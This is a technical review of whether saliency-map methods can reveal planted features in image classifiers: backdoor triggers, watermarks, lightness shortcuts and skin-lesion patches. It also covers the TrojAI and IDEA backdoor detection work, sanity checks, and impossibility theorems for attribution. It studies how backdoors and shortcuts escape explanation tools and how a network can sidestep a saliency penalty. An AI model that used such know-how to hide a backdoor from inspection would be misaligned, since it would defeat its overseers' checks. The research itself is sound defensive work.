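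Making the trigger more visible did not make it easier to find in BackX, and in some cases the wrong answer persisted more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clear trigger is easy to learn, so the network doesn't have to tune its weights to it as finely. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the rise that Zhou and colleagues saw with GradientSHAP, because their watermarks grew larger, whereas the trigger in BackX only became less transparent.

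The result also depends on whether the map explains the class's raw score or its probability. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j \, \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

The sum is the average of all the classes' derivatives, weighted by their probabilities. If a patch of grass raises every class's score equally, it appears in a map of the raw score but cancels out in a map of the probability. In BackX, class activation maps did better with probabilities, while integration-based methods did better with raw scores. The gap narrowed as the number of classes increased.

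Yang and colleagues used these results to choose the settings for their final comparison. They also took absolute values for the gradient-based methods but kept the signs for the others. Each group therefore got settings that suited it, but the researchers chose them using the same test that produced the ranking. The main text says that the integration-based methods explained raw scores, but the appendix says they explained probabilities.

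The reference input also matters for the integration-based methods. In BackX, Integrated Gradients used a black reference, and taking absolute values helped it less on darker images, which are closer to black. Adjusting the scores with references chosen to suit each image improved the integration-based methods on all three collections. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the same sensitivity in a different task. Researchers in that programme computed maps for many clean and backdoored models, then trained a second classifier to tell the two kinds apart. Their results depended heavily on the reference input, especially with Integrated Gradients.

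### Would a person have found the trigger?

In the earlier version of their paper, Casper and colleagues also compared the maps with a blank one. Most methods almost never beat it, and occlusion was the only one that often did. They point out that a map can do worse than a blank one and still be useful, because it can draw a person's attention to the trigger without matching it exactly.

A worked example shows how this can happen. The patch covers 8.2 per cent of the image, so a blank map differs from the mask by 0.082 on average. Suppose another map gives half of the patch a score of 1, the other half 0, and the rest of the image a faint 0.05. Its average difference is

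$$0.041 \times 1 + 0.918 \times 0.05 \approx 0.087$$

This map scores worse than the blank one, even though 47 per cent of its weight is on the patch, almost six times the chance level. A viewer would see a bright spot there.

Casper and colleagues add that a blank map is still a weak baseline. A map that marked only a single pixel of the trigger would beat it. So the comparison shows that most of the maps put a lot of weight in the wrong places, but it can't show whether they would have misled anyone.

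A trial with people could settle that, but the researchers ran one only for a different kind of tool, which generates pictures of what a trigger might look like. They asked 100 people per tool to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and people scored no higher than 50 per cent with any single tool. Finding the trigger is harder with these tools because they work without any image that contains it. A saliency map needs such an image, and someone who has one can also find the trigger by comparing it with images that the model classifies correctly.

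More recent work also shows that a method can locate a trigger without outlining it accurately. *IDEA* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The detector isn't one of the popular saliency methods, but when it raises an alarm it marks the region it identifies as responsible. For triggers that looked like pop-up windows, the centre of the marked region was inside the trigger in 99.3 per cent of correct alarms, but the overlap between region and trigger averaged 0.16 and never exceeded 0.5. A person would nearly always have looked in the right place, but a test that required an overlap of 0.5 would have counted every one of those regions as a failure. For triggers made of typed text, the centre was inside the trigger only 49.4 per cent of the time.

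## Why do the maps sometimes fall to chance?

Two explanations may account for many of the poor results. First, in experiments, many maps highlight whatever stands out in the picture, so they can mark a conspicuous artefact that the network does not use and miss a faint one that it relies on. Second, a theorem proves that Integrated Gradients or SHAP can give a pixel the same score in two models that respond to that pixel in opposite ways.

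### One watermark, three kinds of training

In a prominent 2019 case, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) to a network that distinguished horses from cars. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, and they concluded that the network relied on it. Clark and colleagues designed their watermark study to test whether such a map would look different if the watermark were unrelated to the class.

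In one study, researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it did not help tell cats from dogs. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

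The table shows the AUROC, which is the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training images | Tested on 80/20 watermarks | Tested on balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 watermarks | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced watermarks | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

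The networks in the first row fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so they must have relied on it. We can estimate how strongly if we assume that the scores are normally distributed. Let $g$ be the average gap between a dog's score and a cat's, and let $w$ be the amount that a watermark adds. Measure both in standard deviations of the difference between a random dog's score and a random cat's. Without watermarks the AUROC is $\Phi(g)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.86 gives $g \approx 1.1$. On balanced images, only the dog has a watermark in a quarter of the pairs and only the cat in another quarter, so

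$$\tfrac14 \Phi(g + w) + \tfrac12 \Phi(g) + \tfrac14 \Phi(g - w) = 0.79$$

This gives $w \approx 1.2$. The same values predict an AUROC of 0.93 on the 80/20 images, close to the measured 0.92. Adding the watermark therefore changed the score about as much as replacing an average cat with an average dog.

A method that measured this influence should produce very different maps for the first two kinds of network. Clark and colleagues computed relative importance on 1,440 test photographs with and without the watermark. Chance is 1, and a perfect score would be about 8.3 because the watermark's pixels make up 12 per cent of the image. The table averages the published results for cats and dogs when the watermark is present. The αβ-rule is a version of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives the positive ones more weight.

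| Method | Trained on 80/20 watermarks | Trained on balanced watermarks | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Laplace filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Raw image | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

On the same photographs without the watermark, every score was between 1.0 and 1.2. Each method therefore gave the area more weight when it contained the watermark, whatever the network had learned. The highest scores came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training. Clark and colleagues got similar results when they placed the watermark at random positions instead of always at the top.

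They also calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explained. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent, depending on the method. When they compared only the first two kinds, whether the watermark had been informative explained just 2 to 3 per cent. They conclude that the maps mainly highlight salient features, such as high brightness or sharp local contrast, and that a watermark that appears bright on a map is not evidence that the network relies on it.

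### How much did the training matter?

The figure of 2 to 3 per cent understates the effect of training on the maps that matter here, those of watermarked pictures, because it comes from an analysis that also includes pictures without the watermark. The large difference between the two groups accounts for most of the total variation. For watermarked pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that training explained about 11 per cent of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 20 per cent for the αβ-rule.

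Even so, nobody could reliably tell the networks apart by their maps. If we draw one watermarked picture's score from each kind of network, and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the network that relied on the watermark has the higher score about 70 per cent of the time with Integrated Gradients and 76 per cent with the αβ-rule. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Those scores are averages over five networks, so a single network's map would be a poorer guide.

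The third column of the table is weaker evidence for salience than it looks. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.85 on the 80/20 images, so the watermark affected them. Half the pictures in both the 80/20 and balanced sets have a watermark, so if it had only hidden part of the picture, the networks should have done equally well on both. They did worse when most of the watermarks were on dogs, which suggests that the watermark pushed the score towards "cat". A faithful map would then give the watermark some weight, even though the network had never learned anything about watermarks.

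The second kind of network can also benefit from using those pixels. The watermark is translucent and overlaps with the content of the photograph, so a network has to correct for the lettering to recognise, say, an ear behind it. The watermark could therefore be a suppressor, as in the two-pixel calculation earlier.

Clark and colleagues considered separately whether the maps highlight informative features, suppressors or features new to the network. They rejected each explanation because it could not account for the high scores in all three columns. But a different explanation could hold for each column. The researchers allow for a mixture of causes and say that they cannot completely dismiss informativeness or novelty.

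The measure may also hide a difference between the networks. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so a watermark that counted as evidence for "dog" in one network and for "cat" in another would look the same. The watermark matched the label only 80 per cent of the time, so the first kind of network could improve its accuracy by using the animal as well. If the labels had been assigned by coin toss and the watermark had always matched them, the contrast between the networks might have been larger.

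These objections make it harder to say how much of the weight comes from salience alone, but they do not explain why the first two columns are so close. The watermark moved one kind of network's score as much as the animal did and hardly changed the other kind's accuracy, yet the average weight on the watermark differed by less than a fifth between the two kinds.

### The same pictures with the colours coded backwards

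Reversing the colour code, so that 0 is the brightest value, is a cleaner test because the pictures keep all their information. Clark and colleagues trained networks on the recoded pictures and found them about as accurate as before. The networks trained on 80/20 watermarks also relied on the watermark just as much, as their accuracy again fell on balanced images, from 0.92 to 0.78.

Many of the maps changed anyway. GradientSHAP and LRP with the ε-rule now gave the area less weight when it had a watermark than when it didn't, for all three kinds of training. Integrated Gradients did the same for the two kinds of network trained with watermarks and showed no visible change for the third. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still gave the area more weight when the watermark was there.

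The arithmetic of a single pixel explains the reversal. The watermark changes a pixel of brightness $x$ to

$$1 - m(1 - x)$$

where $m$ is between 0.2 and 0.4 in the logo and text. With $m = 0.2$, a pixel of brightness 0.4 rises to 0.88. Under the usual code, a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value now multiplies by 0.88 instead of 0.4, so the score more than doubles if the gradient stays the same. Under the reversed code, the same pixel goes from 0.6 to 0.12, and the score falls to a fifth.

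The way pixel values are coded can push a map down to chance or below, even when the network certainly uses the feature. For example, GradientSHAP would seem bad at finding pale watermarks to an experimenter who coded white as 0, and good at it to one who coded white as 1.

Clark and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that most of these methods respond more to raw brightness than to edges. A change in the reference input could also explain it. The software's default reference is an image of zeros, which is black under one code and white under the other, and a white watermark barely differs from a white reference. Integrated Gradients may be measuring that difference correctly, but a person looking for artefacts has no reason to want this comparison. The three methods that reversed are also closely related, so their agreement should count for less than three independent results. GradientSHAP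 had a single all-zero reference in this study, so it estimated nearly the same quantity as Integrated Gradients, and the basic LRP rule resembles the gradient multiplied by the input.

### Making the whole picture darker or lighter

In a second study, Clark and colleagues planted a feature that had no particular location in the image. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In one version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In the third, all the pictures had the same distribution of lightness.

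Networks trained on the first version had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar pictures, but only 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. The study tested whether their maps would put more weight on the lightness channel than other networks' maps did.

Every method except Deconvolution gave lightness more weight in light pictures than in dark ones, regardless of training. The other four did this even though a dark picture was as good a clue to "animal" as a light one was to "vehicle".

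The black reference can explain this too. The average lightness was ⅓ in the dark pictures, ½ in the unchanged ones and ⅔ in the light ones. Suppose a network's "vehicle" score rises by $k$ for each unit of lightness. Measured from black, lightness contributes $k/3$ in a dark picture and $2k/3$ in a light one. Measured from an unchanged picture, it contributes $-k/6$ and $+k/6$, so the two clues would have counted equally in absolute value. But someone would have to know in advance that an unchanged picture was the right reference.

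Deconvolution came closest to behaving as a faithful method should. In the networks that relied on lightness, it gave slightly more weight to the lightness channel in both dark and light pictures than in unchanged ones. It showed no such difference in the other networks. Because it doesn't multiply by the pixel value, it avoids the problem with the black reference.

Both studies used one simple network design and, deliberately, the software's default settings.

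### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In an older test, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input. They made a new map after each step. If a method reflects what the network has learned, its map should change.

The maps from Gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, even when none of the trained weights were left. The maps from these last two methods also looked the most like the output of an edge detector.

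The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the weights in several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high when they used absolute scores, but with signed scores it dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

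A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose half of an image's pixels are 0 and half are 1, and two networks have gradients that are independent random numbers from a normal distribution. The networks have nothing in common. If we multiply each gradient by the pixel value, both maps are 0 wherever the image is 0, and the ordinary correlation between their absolute scores is

$$\frac{\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac{2}{\pi}}{\tfrac12 - \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.47$$

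The correlation between the maps' signed scores is 0. All the agreement between the absolute maps comes from the image. This matters for planted-feature tests because most of them use absolute scores.

In a second check, the researchers trained each network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, which left it no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed a lot, but for a handwritten 0, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The researchers also warned that an analyst could mistake an Integrated Gradients map of the memorising network for a legitimate explanation.

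*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good method should respond to the network's weights, but points out that a method can fail the randomization check for other reasons. For example, removing the signs of a map's values can skew the result for methods whose signs carry meaning.

Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still be useless. They list Deconvolution among the methods that fail, although the 2018 paper's summary of its own results names only the two guided methods. For Deconvolution, that paper cites theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that this method and Guided Backpropagation partly reconstruct the input image. In the watermark study, however, the kind of training explained 31 per cent of the variation in Deconvolution's scores,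 a larger share than for any other method.

### Did the choice of pictures cause the failures?

Because a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may highlight it too. Similarity between the two maps therefore doesn't prove that the method ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suggested that photographs with a single centred object cause the same problem.

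In causal inference terms, the task can confound a comparison between networks because it affects both the network, through its training, and the picture on which the experimenter computes the map. One remedy is to compare trained and random networks on several tasks, including some in which the correct map would look different from a random network's map.

In one task, the bottom half of some digits was deleted and a network was trained to detect the deletion. On an intact digit, Guided Backpropagation produced clearly different maps for this network and a random one. In another task, a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing was added to each digit. One network was trained to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and both were 99 per cent accurate. In the examples shown, Gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object was relevant to the network's task.

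In another test, each image contained two small photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of objects. The label was the object from the first group, so the answer for a picture of an espresso and a baboon was "espresso". After training, a ResNet-18 was about 77 per cent accurate. Both methods highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but they highlighted both objects for a random network and for one without the extra training.

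These results show that Guided Backpropagation depends at least partly on the model, because a map that did not depend on the model could not move from one object to the other. Its results on Arras and colleagues' questions about rendered scenes also support this conclusion, since it put 81 per cent of its weight on objects in the right place.

But the original finding still matters to anyone who uses the method on ordinary photographs. If a trained network and a random one produce the same map of a bird, the map gives no information about what the trained network learned about birds, whether or not the method would do better on an espresso and a baboon. Yona and Greenfeld also judged their maps from examples, without measuring the weight on each object. They still think a method must depend on the model, but they fear the check is too weak to choose between methods, because both methods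 they tried pass it on suitable tasks.

### Different models, same score

Salience cannot explain every failure, because some methods can give misleading results even for a model that has a single input and uses no image. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that has two particular properties.

The first is completeness, described earlier for a single reference input. With many reference inputs $X$, the scores $\phi_j$ must add up to the model's output for $x$ minus its average output for $X$:

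$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The second property is linearity, which here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Together, the properties leave no choice for such a model. The score must be

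$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

This formula contains the function's value at $x_j$ and its average over the reference inputs, so it does not show whether the function is rising, falling or flat around $x_j$.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5, the reference is black, and we want to know how a model responds between 0.4 and 0.6. The table gives four models that depend only on this pixel. Each model's output is linear between the listed points.

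| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Response near 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Rises | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Falls | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | 1 |

The score is the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0. Models A, B and C respond to the pixel in three different ways but get the same score. Models A and D behave identically near 0.5 but get different scores.

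The proof generalises this construction. Whatever the model does inside a small range around the pixel's value, a straight line outside that range can be tilted until the formula gives any chosen score. With many reference inputs instead of one, the line has to bring their average output to the right value, which is possible if some of them lie outside the range. The class of models must also include these bent lines. Large enough ReLU networks do, because they compute functions made of linear pieces.

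### What "random guessing" means in the theorem

The theorem concerns a different kind of chance from that of a random map, which scatters its weight over an image. Suppose someone uses a pixel's score to decide whether the model responds to small changes in that pixel. They may use any rule, including a partly random one. Let $q$ be the probability that the rule gives "yes" when the score is 0.

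Models A and B both have a score of 0, so the rule answers "yes" with probability $q$ for each. For model A the right answer is "no", and the rule gives it with probability $1 - q$. For model B the right answer is "yes", with probability $q$. Bilodeau and colleagues define *specificity* as the lowest probability of a correct "no" among all models that don't respond, and *sensitivity* as the lowest probability of a correct "yes" among all the models that respond in the way under test. It follows that

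$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le (1 - q) + q = 1$$

Someone who ignored the score and answered "yes" with probability $q$ would reach exactly 1. No rule based on a complete and linear method can do better, which is what "no better than random guessing" means.

The word "lowest" makes this standard very strict. A rule could give the right answer for every network anyone has ever trained and still fail because it gives the wrong answer for some other model in the class. The theorem therefore shows that the scores cannot guarantee a conclusion about a model if all we know is that it belongs to a rich class. It does not show that a particular trained network will behave like model B or D, so it doesn't conflict with GradientSHAP's good results on watermarks in bird photographs.

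The theorem also concerns small changes, whereas for models A to D an Integrated Gradients score is exactly the change in output when the pixel goes from black to its present value. The score is useful to someone who wants to know the effect of that change. The two-pixel example at the start had the same mismatch, since Integrated Gradients gave each white pixel 0.5 although a small change to either one had no effect.

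### Does it happen with ordinary models?

Bilodeau and colleagues give a case in which the failure is common, and not just possible. Take the model $f(z) = az^2 - z$ at the point $z = 1$, and let the reference inputs have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6. The score and the slope are

$$\phi = 0.4a - 1, \qquad f'(1) = 2a - 1$$

The slope is positive if $a$ is above 0.5, but the score is positive only if $a$ is above 2.5. When $a$ is between these values, the score is negative even though the function is rising. If $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 30 per cent of the time. The general result, which covers other powers of $z$ and similar sets of reference inputs, gives an error rate between 25 and 50 per cent.

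They also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and used 20 test examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output responded. They then checked whether the feature's score could predict if raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether it could identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

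SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all five methods were close to guessing. The theorem doesn't cover Gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, so it can't explain why they also failed on images.

The image results have limited relevance to planted features. The researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, sampled only ten pixels for each test, and changed them one at a time. A single pixel rarely has much effect on an image classifier's output, whereas a watermark consists of many pixels that change together. A map could therefore put most of its weight on a watermark and still poorly predict the effect of a small change to any one pixel.

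For a sufficiently small change, the plain Gradient method is reliable by definition, but the model may behave differently a little further away.

### Running the model many times instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to a feature within a range, one can give the feature random values in that range and see whether the output changes.

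The number of trials depends on how abruptly the model can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ for each unit of change in the feature, and we want to detect a rise of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a range of width $\delta$. If the output reaches a peak of $\varepsilon$ inside the range, it must still be above its starting level for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. A random trial therefore has a probability of at least $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of detecting the rise, and $n$ trials detect it with probability

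$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Unlike a saliency map, the test comes with a guarantee. With $L = 1$, a rise of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, each trial succeeds with probability 0.4, so five trials give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. If the output doesn't respond at all, the test never gives a false alarm.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the test needs roughly 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity of over 90 per cent, which fits a success probability of $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000, per trial. At the same rate, 20 pixels would need about 200 million runs. The test assumes almost nothing about the model, and a method that exploited the structure of real networks could be much faster. Bilodeau and colleagues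 list several such methods, which search for the most influential way to mask an image, but nobody has proved when they are reliable.

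## Why is a missing feature harder to show than a present one?

In the bird experiments, a network that had learned the watermark classified an image as positive if the watermark was there and negative if it wasn't. Both classifications depended on the same rectangle, so a good map should have been bright there for both kinds of image. Zhou and colleagues scored the two kinds separately and found that the maps often highlighted the rectangle better when the watermark was present than when it was missing.

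MIT News reported the finding as true of all the methods and of anomalies in general, but the paper makes the claim only about the watermark and qualifies it with "often". For some of the other artefacts, it isn't obvious which image is missing something. A photograph without the edge blur has sharp detail near its borders, and one without the central dimming has a brighter middle. A method that favours edges or bright pixels might do better on those photographs than on the altered ones.

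The results for watermarked cats and dogs in the previous section followed the same pattern. Saliency maps scored close to chance on pictures without the watermark, even for networks that relied on it.

This weakness affects people who want to know why a network answered "no". If the cancer detector clears a patient because the corner of the X-ray has no timestamp, that corner will probably be dark on the map. Zhou and colleagues warn that saliency maps may mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

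### Two conjectures

Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons but don't test either. One is that the network probably detects the watermark as it would any object, and outputs "negative" by default if it detects nothing. The other is that perturbation-based methods such as LIME can hide an existing watermark but can't create a missing one.

The labels were assigned by coin toss, so "positive" and "negative" were interchangeable. If the default-answer conjecture is right, moving the watermark to the negative images would make the positive ones hard to explain. The same result would follow from the hiding conjecture, so this swap could not distinguish between the two. The hiding conjecture also doesn't apply to most of the methods in the study, because only LIME hid parts of the image.

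### What the formulas do with an empty place

A small network shows how the default answer affects other methods. Suppose a stamp consists of ten white pixels (value 1) in a fixed place $T$ on a black background (value 0). The network has one stamp detector,

$$d = \text{relu}\Big(\sum_{i \in T} x_i - 5\Big)$$

The network's score for "stamp" is $d$ and its score for "no stamp" is $2 - d$. With the stamp, $d = 5$ and the scores are 5 and −3. Without it, $d = 0$ and the scores are 0 and 2, so the network is right both times. The table gives the score of each pixel in $T$ when the map explains the network's answer.

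| Method | Stamp present | Stamp absent |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion with black, one pixel at a time | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, stamped reference | 0 | 0.5 |
| GradientSHAP, half the references stamped | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Gradient gives 0 without the stamp because the detector is far below its threshold, and a tiny change to any pixel leaves it there. Occlusion gives 0 because covering a black pixel with black changes nothing:

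$$\phi_p = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered}) = S(x) - S(x) = 0$$

A grey square would change the image, but it would rarely look like the missing feature. (An exception is a network with a grey square as its backdoor trigger, because the occlusion square might then insert the trigger.)

Integrated Gradients gives a black pixel a score of 0 when the reference is also black, because its factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is then $0 - 0$. This happens however much the network depends on the pixel. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value also give it 0.

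Using the stamped image as the reference reverses the results. Integrated Gradients now detects the missing stamp but not the one that is there, because a stamped image no longer differs from the reference. The asymmetry therefore comes from the choice of reference, and averaging over both kinds removes it in this example. Zhou and colleagues ran GradientSHAP with their whole test set as references, and about half of those images had the artefact. If GradientSHAP also did worse on images without a watermark, the black-pixel argument can't be the reason.

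Grad-CAM has a different problem. If one of its feature maps records where the watermark is, that map is 0 everywhere in an image without a watermark, so it contributes 0 to the saliency map whatever its weight.

In a real photograph, pixels outside the target region also get small scores. If the target region gets almost nothing, these scores determine the region's share of the attribution, which may then be near chance or below it.

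### A network that looks for a green pixel

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied networks that respond to absences. They say that a neuron, a single unit of the network, encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation:

$$f_j(\text{image with the concept}) < f_j(\text{image without it})$$

A network can make a neuron respond to the absence of a concept by keeping the neuron active by default and suppressing it through a negative connection from a unit that detects the concept. A bias or another feature that is usually present can provide the default activity.

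In the simplest trained example, a network must decide whether a 32 by 32 pixel image with a black background contains a green pixel. Each image has 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels in random places, and half also have one green pixel. The network has no biases, and its first layer has only two channels. After training, one channel responded to red and blue and the other to green. The network computed its "no green" score by weighting the red-and-blue channel positively and the green channel negatively, then averaging the result over all pixels.

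The weights themselves matter less than what each pixel contributes, which we can estimate from the published averages. The "no green" score averaged 0.22 on images without a green pixel and fell to −0.11 when the researchers added one. With about ten coloured pixels per image, each contributes about 0.022 to the score, while the green pixel contributes

$$-0.11 - 0.22 = -0.33$$

One green pixel therefore outweighs about 15 of the others.

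Integrated Gradients with a black reference reproduces these contributions, because a network without biases doubles its output when the input doubles. On an image without green, the map gives about 0.022 to each coloured pixel and 0 to every black one. These scores correctly add up to 0.22. But the coloured pixels are equally common in both classes and act only as a bias, so the map highlights only pixels that don't predict the answer.

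Hesse and colleagues also built a motion detector by hand, modelled on neurons in the fruit fly. Its first output subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, and its second averages the two. When something moves only to the right, Integrated Gradients highlights the same movement for both outputs. The maps therefore don't show that leftward motion would cancel the first output and raise the second.

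The definition also includes absences that are not useful. The network learned to lower its "green" score in response to red and blue pixels, so by the definition the score encodes their absence, even though these pixels carry no information about the class. Any unit with a negative connection to something that can appear in an image would meet the definition.

### Do networks trained on photographs use absences?

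To test this on ImageNet networks, Hesse and colleagues took each channel in the last layer before the classifier and found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They searched for 48-by-48-pixel patches that activated the channel least and pasted one into a random corner of each photograph. For comparison, they also pasted random patches and highly activating ones. The table shows the average activation. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the figure is the lowest activation anywhere in the image, so the rows aren't comparable.

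| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Random patches had little effect, even though they also cover part of the photograph and add sharp borders. The least activating patches lowered the activation far more, and did so significantly in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16.

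These counts are less surprising than they look because the researchers picked the patches for their low activations, and nearly every channel responds negatively to some patches. A channel can pass this test even if its negative responses never affect an ordinary decision.

Another experiment on ResNet-50 measured the effect on predictions. For each correctly classified photograph, the researchers found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. However, a patch showing another breed of dog also adds evidence for that breed. When the researchers allowed only changes that raised no neuron's activation, the effect remained but was much smaller, at 8.2 per cent compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches. They consider this smaller effect a conservative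 estimate because they chose the patches using a single channel.

Hesse and colleagues also looked at what the patches contained. For example, one channel that was important for recognising border collies responded negatively to patches from Leonbergers, another breed of dog. They suggest that networks use the absence of features mainly to separate similar classes. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with only three channels, and for each channel they hand-picked three of the eight patches that activated it least. The full sets of eight were more mixed.

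### Explaining a class on images of other classes

One remedy, called non-target attribution, is to explain the score for one class on images from other classes. If a network relies on the absence of a feature to recognise a class, that feature will usually be missing from images of the class but visible in some images of other classes, where the map should give it a negative score.

In the green-pixel example, this means mapping the "no green" score on an image that contains a green pixel. The estimated contributions are −0.33 for the green pixel and 0.22 for all the other pixels combined, so the green pixel gets 60 per cent of the absolute weight while covering about 0.1 per cent of the image. A reader of that map would immediately see that the green pixel lowers the "no green" score.

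The remedy works only for methods that keep negative scores. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes regions that count against the class. A map of absolute values would still highlight the green pixel, but it wouldn't show whether the pixel counted for or against the answer.

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each photograph would also need 999 extra maps. As a shortcut, Hesse and colleagues computed maps only for photographs that contained a channel's least activating patches. The average negative weight was 178 for these photographs, compared with 112 for random ones. Because random photographs also produce so much negative weight, a single negative region is weak evidence that the network relies on a feature's absence. The researchers acknowledge that negative scores can come from noise.

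The remedy also requires images that contain the feature. If a hospital collected only X-rays without timestamps, no map of those X-rays could show that the network's output depends on whether a timestamp is present.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Hesse and colleagues then tested whether these extra maps helped remove a bias. In a standard collection of skin-lesion photographs, many pictures of benign lesions also show colourful patches. They exaggerated this bias by adding artificial patches to every benign training picture and to no malignant one. The training set had 1,168 pictures, half benign and half malignant.

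One known way to discourage such a shortcut is to penalise the network during training for any weight its saliency map puts on the patch. The map usually explains the score for the correct class, which is "benign" here because only benign pictures have patches. Hesse and colleagues added a second penalty for weight on the patch in the map of the "malignant" score for the same pictures, and used Integrated Gradients for both maps. The table gives accuracies averaged over five training runs.

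| Penalty during training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions | Malignant lesions with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| "Benign" map only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Both maps | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The first three columns average the accuracies for benign and malignant lesions. Without a penalty, the network was almost always wrong when the researchers moved the patches to the malignant lesions. Penalising only the "benign" map raised the average accuracy from 0.02 to 0.41, and penalising both maps raised it to 0.59.

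Simple arithmetic shows how the network can get around the usual penalty. Let $p$ be 1 if there is a patch and 0 if not, and suppose the scores are

$$S_{\text{benign}} = u, \qquad S_{\text{malignant}} = v - kp$$

where $u$ and $v$ depend on the lesion. The patch has no effect on the "benign" score, so a map of that score gives it no weight and the penalty is zero. But the prediction depends on the difference between the scores, $u - v + kp$, so the patch still pushes the answer towards "benign" by $k$.

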